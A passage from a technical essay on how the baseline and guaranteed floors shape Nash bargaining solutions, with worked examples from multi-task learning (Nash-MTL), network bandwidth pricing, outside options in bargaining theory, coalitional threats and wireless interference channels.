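2. Among updates of that length, Δ can only be best if the derivative of the objective points the same way as Δ. Otherwise, turning Δ slightly would help. The derivative of the sum of log(g_i · Δ) is the sum of g_i/(g_i · Δ).
3. Up to its length, Δ is therefore a weighted sum of the gradients, Σ α_i g_i, with weights α_i = 1/(g_i · Δ).
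4. Substituting this sum for Δ gives α_i (g_i · Σ_j α_j g_j) = 1 for every task. With the gradients as the columns of a matrix G, this reads GᵀGα = 1/α, where 1/α takes the reciprocal of each weight.

The derivation assumes that the gradients are linearly independent unless the network has already reached a point where no step helps every task.

For two tasks, subtracting one equation from the other gives α_1|g_1| = α_2|g_2|, so the update bisects the angle between the gradients. If g_1 = (10, 0) and g_2 = (−0.6, 0.8), their sum is (9.4, 0.8), and stepping against it makes task 2 worse. Nash-MTL steps against (0.4, 0.8) instead, which improves both tasks by the same amount relative to the length of their gradients.

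Navon and colleagues called scale invariance the only one of Nash's axioms that is unnatural for multi-task learning, but argued that it helps by keeping large gradients from dominating. They tested their method, Nash-MTL, on QM9, a benchmark for predicting molecular properties, and measured the average percentage by which a multi-task network did worse than networks trained on one task each. The result was 62.0% for Nash-MTL, 77.8% for a simple scale-invariant baseline and 177.6% for adding the losses. On this benchmark, most of the improvement over adding the losses therefore seems to come from removing the units rather than from bargaining itself.

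### A baseline that moves with every step

After each update, the new parameters become the baseline for the next bargain. If every step is small and the weights are exact, no task gets worse. But each task keeps any advantage it already had, including one that came from the random initial parameters.

Suppose the losses of tasks A and B are the squared distances from the current parameters to two target points, which lie 10 apart. Training starts 13 from A's target and 7 from B's. Each step bisects the angle between the directions to the two targets, so both distances shrink at the same rate and their difference stays at 6. Training ends on the line between the targets, 8 from A's and 2 from B's, because no step from there helps both tasks. If training had started equally far from both targets, it would have ended 5 from each.

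A single bargain over the whole of training, with the starting losses as the baseline, ends at a different point, about 7.3 from A's target and 2.7 from B's. So solving a Nash bargain at every step doesn't produce the Nash solution from the starting point. The moving baseline has an advantage, though, because replacing a loss by any increasing function of it changes the length of its gradient but not the direction, so the stepwise path stays the same. The endpoint of the single bargain can change. If the losses were plain distances instead of squared ones, it would be 8 from A's target and 2 from B's.

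Calling disagreement "no update" also leaves its meaning partly unclear. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (Shamsian, Navon and colleagues, 2023) describes it as keeping the current parameters and ending the optimization. In practice, a trainer who skipped one step would take the next one, so the realistic fallback would be the losses after the rest of training. Those are much harder to calculate, and it isn't obvious that calculating them would help. The paper covers training in which one main task matters and the others exist to help it. It represents this asymmetry with weights p_i, which change the condition to GᵀGα = p/α, and leaves the baseline at zero.

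### What the successors changed

Most later work keeps "no update" as the baseline and changes how the program finds or applies the weights. *Injecting Imbalance Sensitivity for Multi-Task Learning* (2025) reports that Nash-MTL as implemented often leads to "frequent Pareto failures" and adds a term meant to reduce them. Part of the gap between theory and practice may come from shortcuts, such as recalculating the weights only every few steps. Navon and colleagues suggested this shortcut, which cut the running time by up to ten times on QM9 but sometimes lowered performance noticeably. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025) builds on a different bargaining solution, which is unaffected by any increasing transformation of a loss. Its method ran faster than Nash-MTL in a multi-task reinforcement learning test, even when Nash-MTL updated its weights only once in 100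 training loops.

*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) applies the idea to merging several experts, the specialized subnetworks within a model, into one. Each expert contributes a vector that is used in place of a task gradient, and a baseline of zero again means no change to the parameters.

*A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) rescales the weights to sum to 1, which it reports "greatly stabilizes and smooths training". A plausible reason is that, with K tasks, the exact solution of GᵀGα = 1/α always gives an update of length √K, however small the gradients have become, while rescaled weights let the steps shrink with the gradients. Rescaling doesn't change the update's direction, so the bargain stays the same.

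Limiting the weights does alter the bargain. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies Nash-MTL to a language model trained on several reward objectives at once, and limits each weight to a fixed range for numerical stability. An objective whose gradient has length 0.01 and is at right angles to the other gradients needs a weight of 100. If the limit were 10, the objective would get a tenth of the weight it needs, and the solution would again depend on the units of the reward.

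*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) replaces the moving baseline with a fixed one. Each player controls one block of the parameters, and at a Nash equilibrium no player can lower its own loss by changing only its own block. Training first looks for an approximate Nash equilibrium, then uses the losses there as the disagreement point for a cooperative phase. In an experiment with two networks trained against each other to generate samples, the cooperative phase improved sample quality.

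Gains over a fixed baseline can turn negative during training, so the method passes each gain g through the softplus function, log(1 + e^g), which is always positive. Far below the baseline, the logarithm of softplus is almost equal to g, so a party there counts as it would in a plain sum. Far above the baseline, it is close to log g. Plain softplus therefore lets a party stay below its baseline if the others gain enough, and the point where the objective shifts from g to log g depends on the units of the loss.

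### Language models and agents that serve many users

Several proposals use the Nash product to combine the preferences of people rather than tasks, and they differ in what zero means. For Zhong and colleagues, it is a normalization that they admit is arbitrary. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) represents each person by a language model that reflects their views. A statement's utility for that person is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, so zero means that the model would never produce the statement. Blair and Larson use the probability instead of its logarithm, the more usual reward, because the logarithm is never positive and the product needs non-negative values. They do not argue that zero is the utility anyone would get without a consensus statement.

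Their system chooses a lottery over statements with the largest Nash product. This lottery is in the core, meaning that no group could do better by spending its proportional share of the probability on statements it prefers. The guarantee depends on the zero baseline, because a group containing a third of the people can allocate a third of the probability, and the other two thirds count as worth nothing to its members. If they would prefer having no statement to that outcome, the core would guarantee them less than they could reasonably ask for. In a test with simulated agents and 81 statements, no group could improve on the Nash lottery at any level of polarization, but groups could improve on a uniform lottery and on the statement with the largest sum of utilities.

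*Projection Optimization* (2025) trains language models for several groups of users with a family of averages set by a number p, which gives the plain average at p = 1 and the Nash product in the limit at p = 0. For any p below 1, shifting one group's reward by a constant can change the best policy, so an objective with a milder concern for equality than the Nash product still requires choosing a zero point. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends Nash or egalitarian objectives for training reward models and contrasts balancing the welfare of groups with "preserving a baseline", but a Nash product also needs a baseline to measure each group's welfare from.

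### Which compromise people prefer

Evidence that people judge compromises by the Nash product would support using it, provided they counted from the same baseline. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared people's support for the Nash product with their support for the sum. Participants read that the local health department had three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and picked the "best compromise". Each proposal improved one thing for each group, such as the cost of a medical visit or the number of days to wait for one. The main set of scenarios used improvements of 1, 51 or 101. The product and the sum were highest for different proposals in only 162 of 19,657 such scenarios, and the experiment used scenarios from those 162.

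One proposal cuts the cost of a visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another cuts it by $51 for everyone. The unequal proposal has the larger sum, 203 to 153, and the equal one has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201. Some participants also saw charts with bars whose total area matched the sum, boxes whose volume matched the product, or both. There were 102 participants in each condition and 216 answers to scenarios where the rules disagreed. Random guessing would match each rule 33 percent of the time.

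| Charts shown | Chose the Nash product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Area (sum) | 76% | 12% |
| Volume (product) | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

Support for the product was highest among people who saw the chart representing the sum, so the charts did not simply push people towards the rule they showed. People without charts may have struggled with the numbers, since only 42 percent chose the right proposal when both rules agreed on it. The product also did better than a rule that maximizes the smallest utility and a sum with a penalty for inequality. All participants were adults in the United States.

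Moore and colleagues set the disagreement point inconsistently. In one footnote they restrict utilities to 1 or more and put the disagreement point at 1, while in another they assume an absolute gain from zero. Their formula multiplies the improvements without subtracting anything, so the baseline is effectively the status quo, with no improvement. Their example scenario gives each group's improvement but not what the group pays now.

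The choice of baseline can change which proposal the Nash product favors in the same scenario. Suppose every group already had a discount of 40 dollars and the designer counted the whole discount as utility. The outcomes would be 41, 141 and 141 under the unequal proposal and 91 for each group under the equal one, giving products of 815,121 and 753,571. The Nash product would recommend the unequal proposal, although nobody's bill had changed. The recommendation switches at a discount of about 30 dollars. The experiment is good evidence that people prefer the product to the sum when both count improvements on the present. It did not test whether people would use the present as the baseline, or whether they would make allowances for a group that pays more to begin with.

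### Counting from what each party has now

Suppose A now holds 60 units of an 80-unit link and B holds 20, and an upgrade raises the capacity to 100. With the status quo as the disagreement point, A and B split the 20-unit surplus equally, so A gets 70 units and B gets 30. With a baseline of zero, each gets 50.

The argument for the status quo is that nobody loses. The even split takes 10 units from A, so if A can veto the upgrade, it has reason to, and B would stay at 20 units instead of getting 30. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) applies the same principle in a system that proposes settlements. The system takes each party's fallback as an input and steers away from outcomes below it because the party would reject them. The status quo is also easier to measure than most alternatives, since it has already happened.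 Nash used it when he measured Bill's and Jack's gains relative to the goods they already owned.

The argument against the status quo baseline is that it carries past advantage forward. A keeps its 40-unit lead however much the link grows, so a 200-unit link is split 120/80. The lead shrinks in proportion as the link grows, but the objective doesn't depend on how A got it. If B had only 20 units because an earlier operator treated it unfairly, maximizing the Nash product gives A and B equal gains and leaves the unfair gap in place. Singh and colleagues warn that AI agents trained on historical bargaining records similarly reproduce demographic disparities in the outcomes.

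A status quo baseline also rewards users for taking capacity from each other. If A takes one unit from B just before the operator records the baselines, A's baseline rises by one, B's falls by one, and the split moves from 70/30 to 71/29, so A keeps the whole unit. An operator can weaken this incentive by using holdings from a date before anyone knew they would determine the baselines. If the link shrinks to 60 units, the status quo baseline gives no solution, because no split leaves both users with at least what they had.

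The principle that nobody should lose does not by itself justify the 70/30 split, because any split that gives A between 60 and 80 units leaves both users at least as well off as before. The designer could count only a fraction s of each user's current holding as the baseline, which gives A 50 + 20s units. At s = 0.5, A keeps exactly 60 and B receives all 20 new units. Choosing 70/30 instead requires a further argument that A's larger holding entitles A to half of the growth.

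## Guaranteed minimums and outside options: subtract them or impose them as constraints

In the upgrade example, the designer can protect what A and B already hold without putting it in the baseline. The program maximizes the plain product of the two allocations, subject to A getting at least 60 units and B at least 20. The result is 60/40, whereas the status quo baseline gave 70/30. The designer faces the same choice with a guaranteed minimum, which is a level the system promises a party whatever else happens, and with an outside option. Either can be subtracted inside the product or used only as a floor.

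### The two rules on the same numbers

Suppose an operator promises A some of a link's 100 units and promises B nothing. Subtracting the promise from A's allocation in the Nash product gives A the promise plus half of what remains. If the promise is instead imposed as a constraint, the objective is the plain product of the two allocations, and A gets the larger of 50 units and the promised amount.

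| Promise to A | Split if the designer subtracts it | Split if it is a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| 20 | 60/40 | 50/50 |
| 40 | 70/30 | 50/50 |
| 60 | 80/20 | 60/40 |
| 80 | 90/10 | 80/20 |

Under subtraction, each unit promised to A raises A's share by half a unit. Under a floor, promises up to 50 don't change A's share, and each promised unit beyond that raises it by a full unit. The difference is largest at a promise of 50, where A gets 75 units under subtraction and 50 under a floor. A low floor has no effect because it removes only splits that weren't optimal, and by Nash's independence axiom, removing those doesn't change the solution.

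With more parties, a floor gives each party the larger of its promise and a common amount t, set so that the allocations use up the capacity. With a capacity of 100 and promises of 40, 10 and 10, t is 30, and the allocations are 40, 30 and 30. Subtraction adds a third of the 40-unit surplus to each promise, which gives 53.3, 23.3 and 23.3. Both rules keep all three promises, but the two parties with smaller promises each get 6.7 units more with a floor.

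The two rules give closer results when the link is crowded than when it has spare capacity. If ten users share a 100-unit link and only A has a guaranteed minimum of 40, subtraction gives A 46 units and everyone else 6, while a floor gives A 40 and everyone else about 6.7. If two users share a 200-unit link, subtraction gives A 120 and the other user 80, while the floor has no effect and each gets 100.

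Errors in the minimum also affect the two rules differently. Suppose the promise to A in the two-user example is an estimate of A's needs that could be off by 10 either way. If the estimate is 40, A's allocation ranges from 65 to 75 under subtraction but stays at 50 under a floor. If the estimate is 70, A's allocation ranges only from 80 to 90 under subtraction, but from 60 to 80 under a floor.

Using a floor doesn't free the designer from choosing a baseline. With the satisfaction survey that adds 20 to A's score, a plain product still gives A only 40 units, even if A has a floor of 30. A complete objective therefore has two lists of levels:

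maximize the sum of log(u_i − d_i), subject to u_i ≥ m_i for every party

A designer can subtract a promise by entering it in d or impose it as a floor by entering it in m, and can do both with different levels. If A already holds 20 units and the operator promises A at least 70, setting d_A = 20 alone would give A 60 units, and the floor m_A = 70 raises this to 70.

### Minimum rates in communication networks

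Network engineers have long subtracted guaranteed minimums. Yaïche, Mazumdar and Rosenberg (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Bandwidth Allocation and Pricing in Broadband Networks*, studied connections that can speed up or slow down as the network gets less or more busy. Each connection has a minimum rate m_i, which the network guarantees, and a peak rate, above which extra capacity is useless to it. The network chooses the rates x_i with the largest product

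(x_1 − m_1) × (x_2 − m_2) × … × (x_N − m_N)

among those that respect the minimums, the peaks and the capacity of every link. If all the minimums are zero, this gives what network engineers call proportional fairness, a standard that Frank Kelly had introduced a few years earlier.

The solution assigns a price to each link, equal to the amount by which one more unit of capacity there would raise the sum of the logs. A link with spare capacity has a price of zero. If p_i is the total price of the links that connection i crosses, then

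x_i = m_i + 1/p_i

unless this exceeds the peak rate, in which case the connection gets its peak. On a single link of 100 units with minimums of 40 and 0, the price is 1/30 and the rates are 70 and 30. No central computer has to solve the problem. Each link adjusts its own price according to the traffic it measures, and each sender adjusts its rate to the total price along its route.

A floor would change only the scheme's rate rule, making the rate the larger of m_i and 1/p_i. On the single link, the price would fall to 1/50.

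When a connection crosses more than one link, the choice also affects how much traffic the network carries. Suppose A's connection crosses two links of 100 units each, B uses only the first link and C uses only the second. With no minimums, A gets 33.3 units and the others get 66.7 each, for a total of 166.7, because A's traffic takes capacity on both links. If the operator guarantees A 40 units, a floor gives A 40 and the others 60 each, for a total of 160. Subtraction gives A 60 and the others 40 each, for a total of 140. The guarantee therefore reduces total traffic by 6.7 units with a floor and by 26.7 with subtraction.

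Yaïche and colleagues describe the minimum both as a guarantee that the network must provide and as the performance without which the user "will not enter the game". The second description fits a floor better than a baseline, since a user who needs only 40 units to take part will also take part at 50. Their pricing scheme is a stronger reason to subtract the minimum. Each user pays a fixed tariff for its minimum, plus a charge for capacity above it that depends on congestion along the user's route. Users declare a budget for this extra capacity, and those who share the same links divide it in proportion to their budgets, up to their peak rates. If A has a minimum of 40 and a budget of 1, and B has no minimum and a budget of 2, the surplus of 60 splits into 20 and 40, and the rates are 60 and 40. A user with no budget gets just its minimum.

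Under a floor, a user who paid the tariff for 40 units could end up with the same 50 as a user who paid nothing. Whether that would be unfair depends on what the tariff buys. If it buys a reserved block of capacity, the user should have the block and then compete for the rest. If it buys insurance against a crowded link, the user has lost nothing by not needing it. An operator should state which of these it is selling. (Charging for minimums also makes it costly to claim a larger one than necessary.)

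### Income during talks and offers from elsewhere

Bargaining theory gives a reason to prefer a floor for outside options. The reason depends on when a party would receive its fallback, as the alternating-offers models that Binmore and colleagues published in 1986 show.

Suppose A and B will share 100 units every day once they agree, and they make one offer a day. Until then, A sends 40 units a day over an old connection and B sends nothing. Both are impatient, so that a day's delay cuts the value of an agreement by 10 percent. Let a be A's allocation when A makes the offer, and b the allocation that B offers A. If A refuses B's offer, A gets 40 units today and can expect a from tomorrow. B, after a refusal, gets nothing today and can expect 100 − b from tomorrow. Each side offers the other just enough to make refusing pointless, so

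b = 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × a

100 − a = 0.9 × (100 − b)

The solution is a = 71.6 and b = 68.4. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of making the first offer disappears, and both numbers approach 70. Maximizing the Nash product after subtracting 40 from A's utility also gives 70. The old connection helps A because it reduces what A loses by waiting.

The same equations apply when delay itself does no harm but each refusal carries a 10 percent chance that an outside event ends the negotiation, leaving A with 40 units and B with none. The fallback then helps A because A loses less if the talks end.

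Now suppose A has no old connection, but another operator would give A 40 units a day if A left for good. With no income during the talks, the equations give a = 52.6 and b = 47.4. A can threaten to leave unless B offers more than 47.4, but leaving would give A only 40, so B has no reason to believe the threat, and the other operator's offer doesn't affect the deal. If the other operator offered 60, A would leave if B offered less, so B has to offer 60. B has no reason to offer more, and as the time between offers shrinks, the deal approaches 60/40. Economists call this the *outside option principle*. An option to leave for good matters only if it beats the bargain the party would otherwise get, and then it acts as a floor.

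Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, survey this work and distinguish three ways for talks to fail: the parties never settle, an outside event ends the talks, or a party walks out. When both impatience and outside events push the parties to settle, the level to subtract for party i is

q_i = λ b_i / (λ + ρ_i)

where b_i is what the party would have after an outside event, λ is the rate at which such events occur, ρ_i is the party's discount rate, and endless talks are worth zero. Suppose an outside event would leave A with 40 units and B with nothing, and both discount the future at 1 percent a day. If talks collapse at a rate of 9 percent a day, then q is 36 for A and the split is 68/32. If the two rates are the other way round, q is 4 and the split is 52/48. (When the discount rates differ, the product also needs exponents, which favor the more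 patient party.) What a party would get by walking out does not appear in the formula and enters only as a floor. If both parties could get more by walking out than the solution gives them, they will not agree at all.

The survey notes that economists modeling wage negotiations often put the worker's best alternative job into the baseline anyway. Suppose a worker produces 100 dollars a day and has an offer of 40 a day from another employer. During a strike, the worker would receive 20 a day from a strike fund and the firm would earn nothing. The strike pay goes into the baseline because the worker receives it while the dispute lasts, and the predicted wage is 60. The other job pays less than that, so it has no effect. Subtracting the 40 in place of the strike pay would raise the predicted wage to 70.

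The principle depends on details of the procedure. In the model above, a party can leave only after hearing the other side's offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that Avner Shaked found many possible outcomes when a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, as in a quick telephone deal, because a claim that an offer is final may then be credible. They also find it "worrying" that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options in a somewhat different model.

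When there is private information, an outside option can even hurt the party that holds it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* studies a seller who doesn't know how much the buyer values the good. A buyer with a low valuation can signal it by responding slowly. If the seller can stop bargaining and sell on the open market, delay becomes harder to use as a signal. Buyers with high valuations then no longer always accept the seller's offer immediately, and the seller is worse off for having the option. Neither subtracting the outside option nor imposing it as a constraint can reproduce this effect, because raising a party's baseline or floor never lowers its utility while the feasible set stays the same.

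### Is the principle a reason for a designer?

All these models describe negotiators, and in their 1989 survey Binmore and colleagues say the theory has only "peripheral relevance" to how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. A designer who isn't trying to imitate negotiators therefore needs a separate argument.

One argument for subtraction is that the parties should divide only what cooperation adds. If A could have 40 units elsewhere and B could have none, an agreement creates 60 new units. An even split of the link gives A only 10 of them and B 50. Subtraction gives each party 30 of the new units, which many people regard as the fair division. A similar idea appears in the Talmud's rule for a disputed garment, under which each claimant concedes whatever it does not claim and the two share the rest equally. If A claims the whole link and B claims 60 units, B concedes 40 to A and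 they split the remaining 60, which also gives 70/30.

The argument for a floor is that A will never use the other offer, so it is odd for B to give A 20 units because of it. If the other operator raised its offer from 30 to 40, subtraction would move 5 units from B to A although nothing about the link or its users had changed. The choice between the two methods depends on whether the alternative counts as something A brings to the deal or only as a reason A might decline it. An old connection that A would shut down and merge into the shared link is a contribution, while a competitor's offer is only a reason to decline.

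### What people do in the laboratory

Binmore and colleagues compared the two predictions in a 1989 experiment. They call subtraction "split-the-difference" and the floor "deal-me-out", after the move of leaving to take the outside option. The two rules differ most clearly when the outside option is too small to be worth taking. The floor predicted the outcomes well compared with subtraction, the conventional method.

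This is good evidence against subtracting outside options in a model of bargaining, though a general liking for equal splits would also produce the results that deal-me-out predicts when the option is small. Larger options distinguish these explanations, because an even split then gives one side less than it could get by refusing. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had subjects earn their disagreement payoffs instead of receiving them at random. About a quarter of the time, one side's disagreement payoff exceeded half of the money available. Some subjects bargained freely, while others made simultaneous demands in Nash's demand game. Subjects still responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts.

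In those experiments the payoff was what a subject received if the pair failed to agree, so in theory it should be subtracted. The 2013 study by the same two economists found a response about half as strong as subtraction predicts. On the link, half the predicted response to a fallback of 40 would give 60/40, midway between the results of subtraction and a floor. Neither rule matches what people do in every setting, so a designer who wants to predict human settlements could fit a baseline between zero and the full fallback to data.

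### Groups that could leave together

So far each party has had only its own fallback, but some options may be available only to a group. Suppose A, B and C share the 100 units, and another operator would give A and B 80 units between them if they left together. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, give axioms for such problems. They use "threat" to mean only what a group could secure for its own members. A group blocks an outcome if it has an alternative that is better for every member. Ray and Vohra prove that the only rule satisfying their axioms is to maximize the product of gains over the individual disagreement payoffs, among the outcomes that no group blocks.

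The rule subtracts individual disagreement payoffs and uses the groups' alternatives only as constraints. With disagreement payoffs of zero, the solution without these constraints is 33.3 units each, which gives A and B 66.7 together. If the other operator offered A and B 60, the offer would have no effect. An offer of 80 would block the equal split, and if A and B could divide the 80 however they liked, the solution would give them 40 each and leave 20 for the third party.

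Most of the axioms are Nash's, adapted to groups and to rules that may pick several outcomes. The new one, the *expansion axiom*, produces the asymmetry. Suppose that payoffs are measured from the disagreement point and that the solution picks x from two outcomes x and y, neither of which any group blocks. The axiom requires that the solution still pick x under at least one enlargement of the payoffs. An enlargement multiplies each party's payoffs in both outcomes by the same factor, greater than one, and leaves the groups' alternatives unchanged. The factor may differ between parties.

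Ray and Vohra test the axiom on a rule that subtracts groups' alternatives. The outcomes are (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4), and the first two parties could leave together and divide 2, an average of 1 each. The rule therefore subtracts 1 from each of their payoffs and nothing from the third party's. The products are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 and 1 × 1 × 4 = 4, so the rule picks both outcomes. If the payoffs in both outcomes grow by 10 percent while the pair's alternative stays at 2, the products become 5.82 and 6.34, and the rule picks only (2, 2, 4). Ray and Vohra show that the same happens for every other enlargement, so the rule violates the axiom. Without the subtraction, the products are 9 and 16, and any enlargement multiplies both by the same number, so the ranking never changes.

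Ray and Vohra consider the axiom a weak assumption because it applies only when two outcomes tie. A critic could reply that it rules out a reasonable view: if a group's alternative is evidence of what its members contribute, it should carry less weight as the available payoffs grow. The subtracting rule behaves this way. The theorem shows what a designer must give up to subtract group alternatives, and some designers may be willing to do so.

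The theorem doesn't settle how to treat individual outside options. In Ray and Vohra's framework, a party's disagreement payoff (what it gets if no group forms) can differ from what it gets by going off alone. A designer who keeps the two separate imposes the payoff from going alone as a floor, while one who insists that they are the same has to subtract it. The axioms alone don't decide between these treatments, but the outside option principle does for parties that would have to leave the talks to take their outside option.

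Group floors also raise the question of whether the group could agree on how to divide what it gets by leaving. If A and B had to bargain over the 80 units, they would settle on 40 each, so their only credible threat is to leave and take 40 each. They would leave only if both gained, so C can prevent the exit by ensuring that one of them gets 40. The allocations (40, 30, 30) and (30, 40, 30) both do this, and each has a product of 36,000, which is higher than the 32,000 of (40, 40, 20). Because these two allocations tie, the designer needs a further rule, such as a lottery, to choose between A and B.

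Counting only credible threats can also make an otherwise infeasible problem solvable. If each pair among three users could leave with 80 units and divide them freely, every pair would need at least 80, which is impossible with 100 units in total. If each pair could credibly threaten only a 40/40 split, giving 40 units to any two users and 20 to the third would be enough.

In principle, finding the credible threats means solving the problem for every small group before moving on to larger ones. Ray and Vohra prove that when feasible sets are convex, the designer can instead calculate each group's ordinary Nash solution, ignoring the groups inside it, and use that as the group's threat. With ten users this still leaves 1,012 groups, so in practice a designer would list only those that could plausibly leave together.

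### Choosing between a baseline and a floor

For each level, the designer can ask whether the party would have to give up the agreement to get it. An outside offer that a party can take only by leaving belongs in the floor. A level belongs in the baseline if the party receives it while there is no agreement, would have it after an accidental breakdown, or has bought or contributed it on the understanding that it would also share in the rest. A promise meant as protection, such as enough capacity to keep an emergency line working, belongs in the floor, because the party needs the line to work but has no claim to a larger share of everything else.

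An agent can have both a baseline to subtract and a floor to impose as a constraint. If A's old connection carries 40 units now and A could also leave for an operator offering 75, the baseline is 40 and the floor is 75. Subtracting 40 without the floor would give A 70, so the floor binds and A gets 75. Using 75 as both the baseline and the floor would give A 87.5.

The test is less useful when nobody can actually leave, since it then depends on an imagined negotiation.

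Neither rule works when the levels add up to more than the parties can share, and the right response depends on where the levels come from. If they are outside options, say 60 units for A and 50 for B, a link with a capacity of 100 can't match both. A and B should not make a deal, so a program that reports no solution is correct.

If the promised minimums exceed the capacity, the operator has to break at least one promise. Yaïche and colleagues assume that the spare capacity on every link exceeds the sum of the minimums. Otherwise, they add, their results hold for the connections that can get more than their minimum. This leaves open which connections those should be. Suppose the promises are 60, 50 and 10 on a link of 100. Refusing the third user doesn't free enough capacity, so the operator has to refuse the first or the second. Under subtraction, refusing the first leaves a surplus of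 40 and a Nash product of 400, while refusing the second leaves a surplus of 30 and a product of 225. Choosing the larger product would therefore turn away the user with the largest promise, who may have paid the most for it.

The operator could instead cut the promises. Cutting all three by the same proportion gives 50, 41.7 and 8.3 units, while cutting each by the same amount gives 53.3, 43.3 and 3.3. The proportional cut takes 1.7 units from the smallest user, and the equal cut takes 6.7, two thirds of its promise. The Nash product can't be used to choose between these cuts, because the reduced promises use up the whole link and leave no surplus to divide. The operator has to set the rule for cuts separately, preferably before it sells the promises, and have the program apply it before calculating any product.

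## Computing or eliciting what happens without agreement

A designer can read a promised minimum from a contract and an outside offer from a price list. When neither exists, the designer has to work out what the parties would do if nobody coordinated them. This is usually taken to be a Nash equilibrium, in which no party gains by changing its own action alone. Suppose that without coordination A and B would both send too much at once, and the collisions would leave A with 30 units and B with 10. With d = (30, 10), the surplus over d is 60 units, and the split is 60 units for A and 40 for B.

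### Two transmitters on the same frequencies

Wireless engineers worked this idea out in detail. *Cooperative game theory and the Gaussian interference channel* (Leshem and Zehavi, 2007) studies pairs of transmitters and receivers that share a frequency band, so each pair's signal is noise to the others. A pair's utility is the rate at which it can send data.

Without cooperation, each transmitter puts its power where its receiver hears the least noise, and the others adjust in turn until nobody wants to change. If the band is equally good throughout, every transmitter ends up spreading its power evenly over all of it. With two pairs, the first pair's rate per unit of bandwidth is then

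½ log₂(1 + S_1 / (1 + a S_2))

where S_1 and S_2 are the strengths of the two signals relative to background noise, and a S_2 is the interference that the first receiver hears from the second transmitter. If the pairs cooperate, they divide the band. A pair with a share ρ concentrates all its power there and sends, without interference,

(ρ/2) log₂(1 + S_1/ρ)

The Nash solution is the division with the largest product of gains over the competitive rates.

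In one example, the signals are 100 and 31.6 times as strong as the noise, with a = 0.4 for the first receiver and 0.7 for the second. When the pairs compete, their rates are 1.53 and 0.27. The Nash solution gives the first pair about two thirds of the band and raises the rates to 2.44 and 1.08, which are 1.6 and 4 times the competitive rates. With zero baselines, the Nash product would divide the band almost in half and give rates of 1.96 and 1.47. The first pair has the better fallback partly because it interferes more with the second pair than the second does with it, a problem discussed in a later section.

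Sometimes no division of the band improves on competition for everyone. To check, the designer finds the smallest share of the band with which each pair could match its competitive rate. Those shares are about 38 and 6 percent in the example, so there is plenty left to bargain over. Leshem and Zehavi prove, for any number of pairs on an even band, that a Nash solution exists exactly when these shares add up to no more than the whole band. (They had stated the sufficient half of this for two pairs in an earlier paper, *Bargaining Over the Interference Channel*.)

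The condition fails when interference is weak. If a is 0.1 for both receivers and both signals are 20 times as strong as the noise, each pair gets 1.47 by competing and only 1.34 from half the band. For two equal pairs with this interference, dividing the band helps only when the signals are more than 40 times as strong as the noise. The test covers only divisions by frequency or time, so another way of sharing the band might still beat competition.

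Two pairs can find the solution by sorting when some frequencies suit one pair better than the other. Suppose the band has four slices on which the first pair, transmitting alone, could send 8, 6, 4 and 2 units, and the second pair 2, 3, 4 and 6. If they compete over the whole band, the first pair sends 7 units and the second sends 2.

1. Sort the slices by the ratio of the first pair's rate to the second's. They are already in order, with ratios of 4, 2, 1 and 1/3.
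2. Give the first pair one slice, then two, then three, and calculate both gains each time. The gains are 1 and 11, then 7 and 8, then 11 and 4.
3. Stop at the first slice whose ratio is no higher than the ratio of the gains. This is the third slice, because 1 is less than 11/4.
4. Divide that slice so that the two ratios match, or give all of it to the second pair if they can't. Here the first pair gets an eighth of it, and both gains are 7.5.

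The rule works because giving a slice to the first pair raises the sum of the logs by that pair's rate on the slice divided by that pair's gain, and lowers the sum by the same quantity for the second pair. Sorting takes most of the time, so the method stays fast with thousands of slices. With more than two pairs, the designer needs a general convex solver. With N pairs, at most N(N − 1)/2 slices have to be shared, provided no two slices have the same ratio of rates for any two pairs. If there are many slices, giving each shared slice to a single pair loses little.

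Leshem and Zehavi simulated two pairs on a band of 32 slices with randomly varying reception. The pair that improved less still sent between 1.5 and 3.5 times as much data as under competition. On an even band with a = 0.7 for both receivers, the total rate was up to 5.5 times the competitive one. These figures measure the value of cooperating, but they don't show that competition is the right baseline, since the simulations didn't compare the Nash solution with the solutions that other baselines give.

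Leshem and Zehavi use the competitive equilibrium as the disagreement point because a pair that can get 1.53 by competing will refuse a division that gives it less. They also criticize earlier work that subtracted an arbitrary minimum rate, because such minimums can leave the problem without a solution. The parties can already reach the equilibrium, so if no deal beats it, the designer can leave it in place. Their program computes the equilibrium from channel measurements, so no user has to report what it would have got without a deal.

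### Training by competition first and bargaining second

*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, the optimizer that bargains from a fixed baseline, takes the same approach to neural networks. Its main test trains a network to solve the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow. The network consists mostly of three smaller networks, one each for the left, center and right of the domain. In the competitive phase, each smaller network is a player that adjusts only its own parameters to reduce the error in its own region. The phase ends when every player's gradient, averaged over its parameters, falls below 0.01, which took about 36 of the 500 training steps. The optimizer then trains the whole network by bargaining, with the three errors at the end of that phase as the disagreement point.

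The table gives the total error on new points, averaged over ten runs. The initial step size applies to the bargaining phase and to all the rival methods.

| Initial step size | Two-phase method | PCGrad | MultiAdam | Best version of DualCone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.153 | 1.215 | 1.725 | 1.265 |
| 0.001 | 1.293 | 1.873 | 1.927 | 1.973 |
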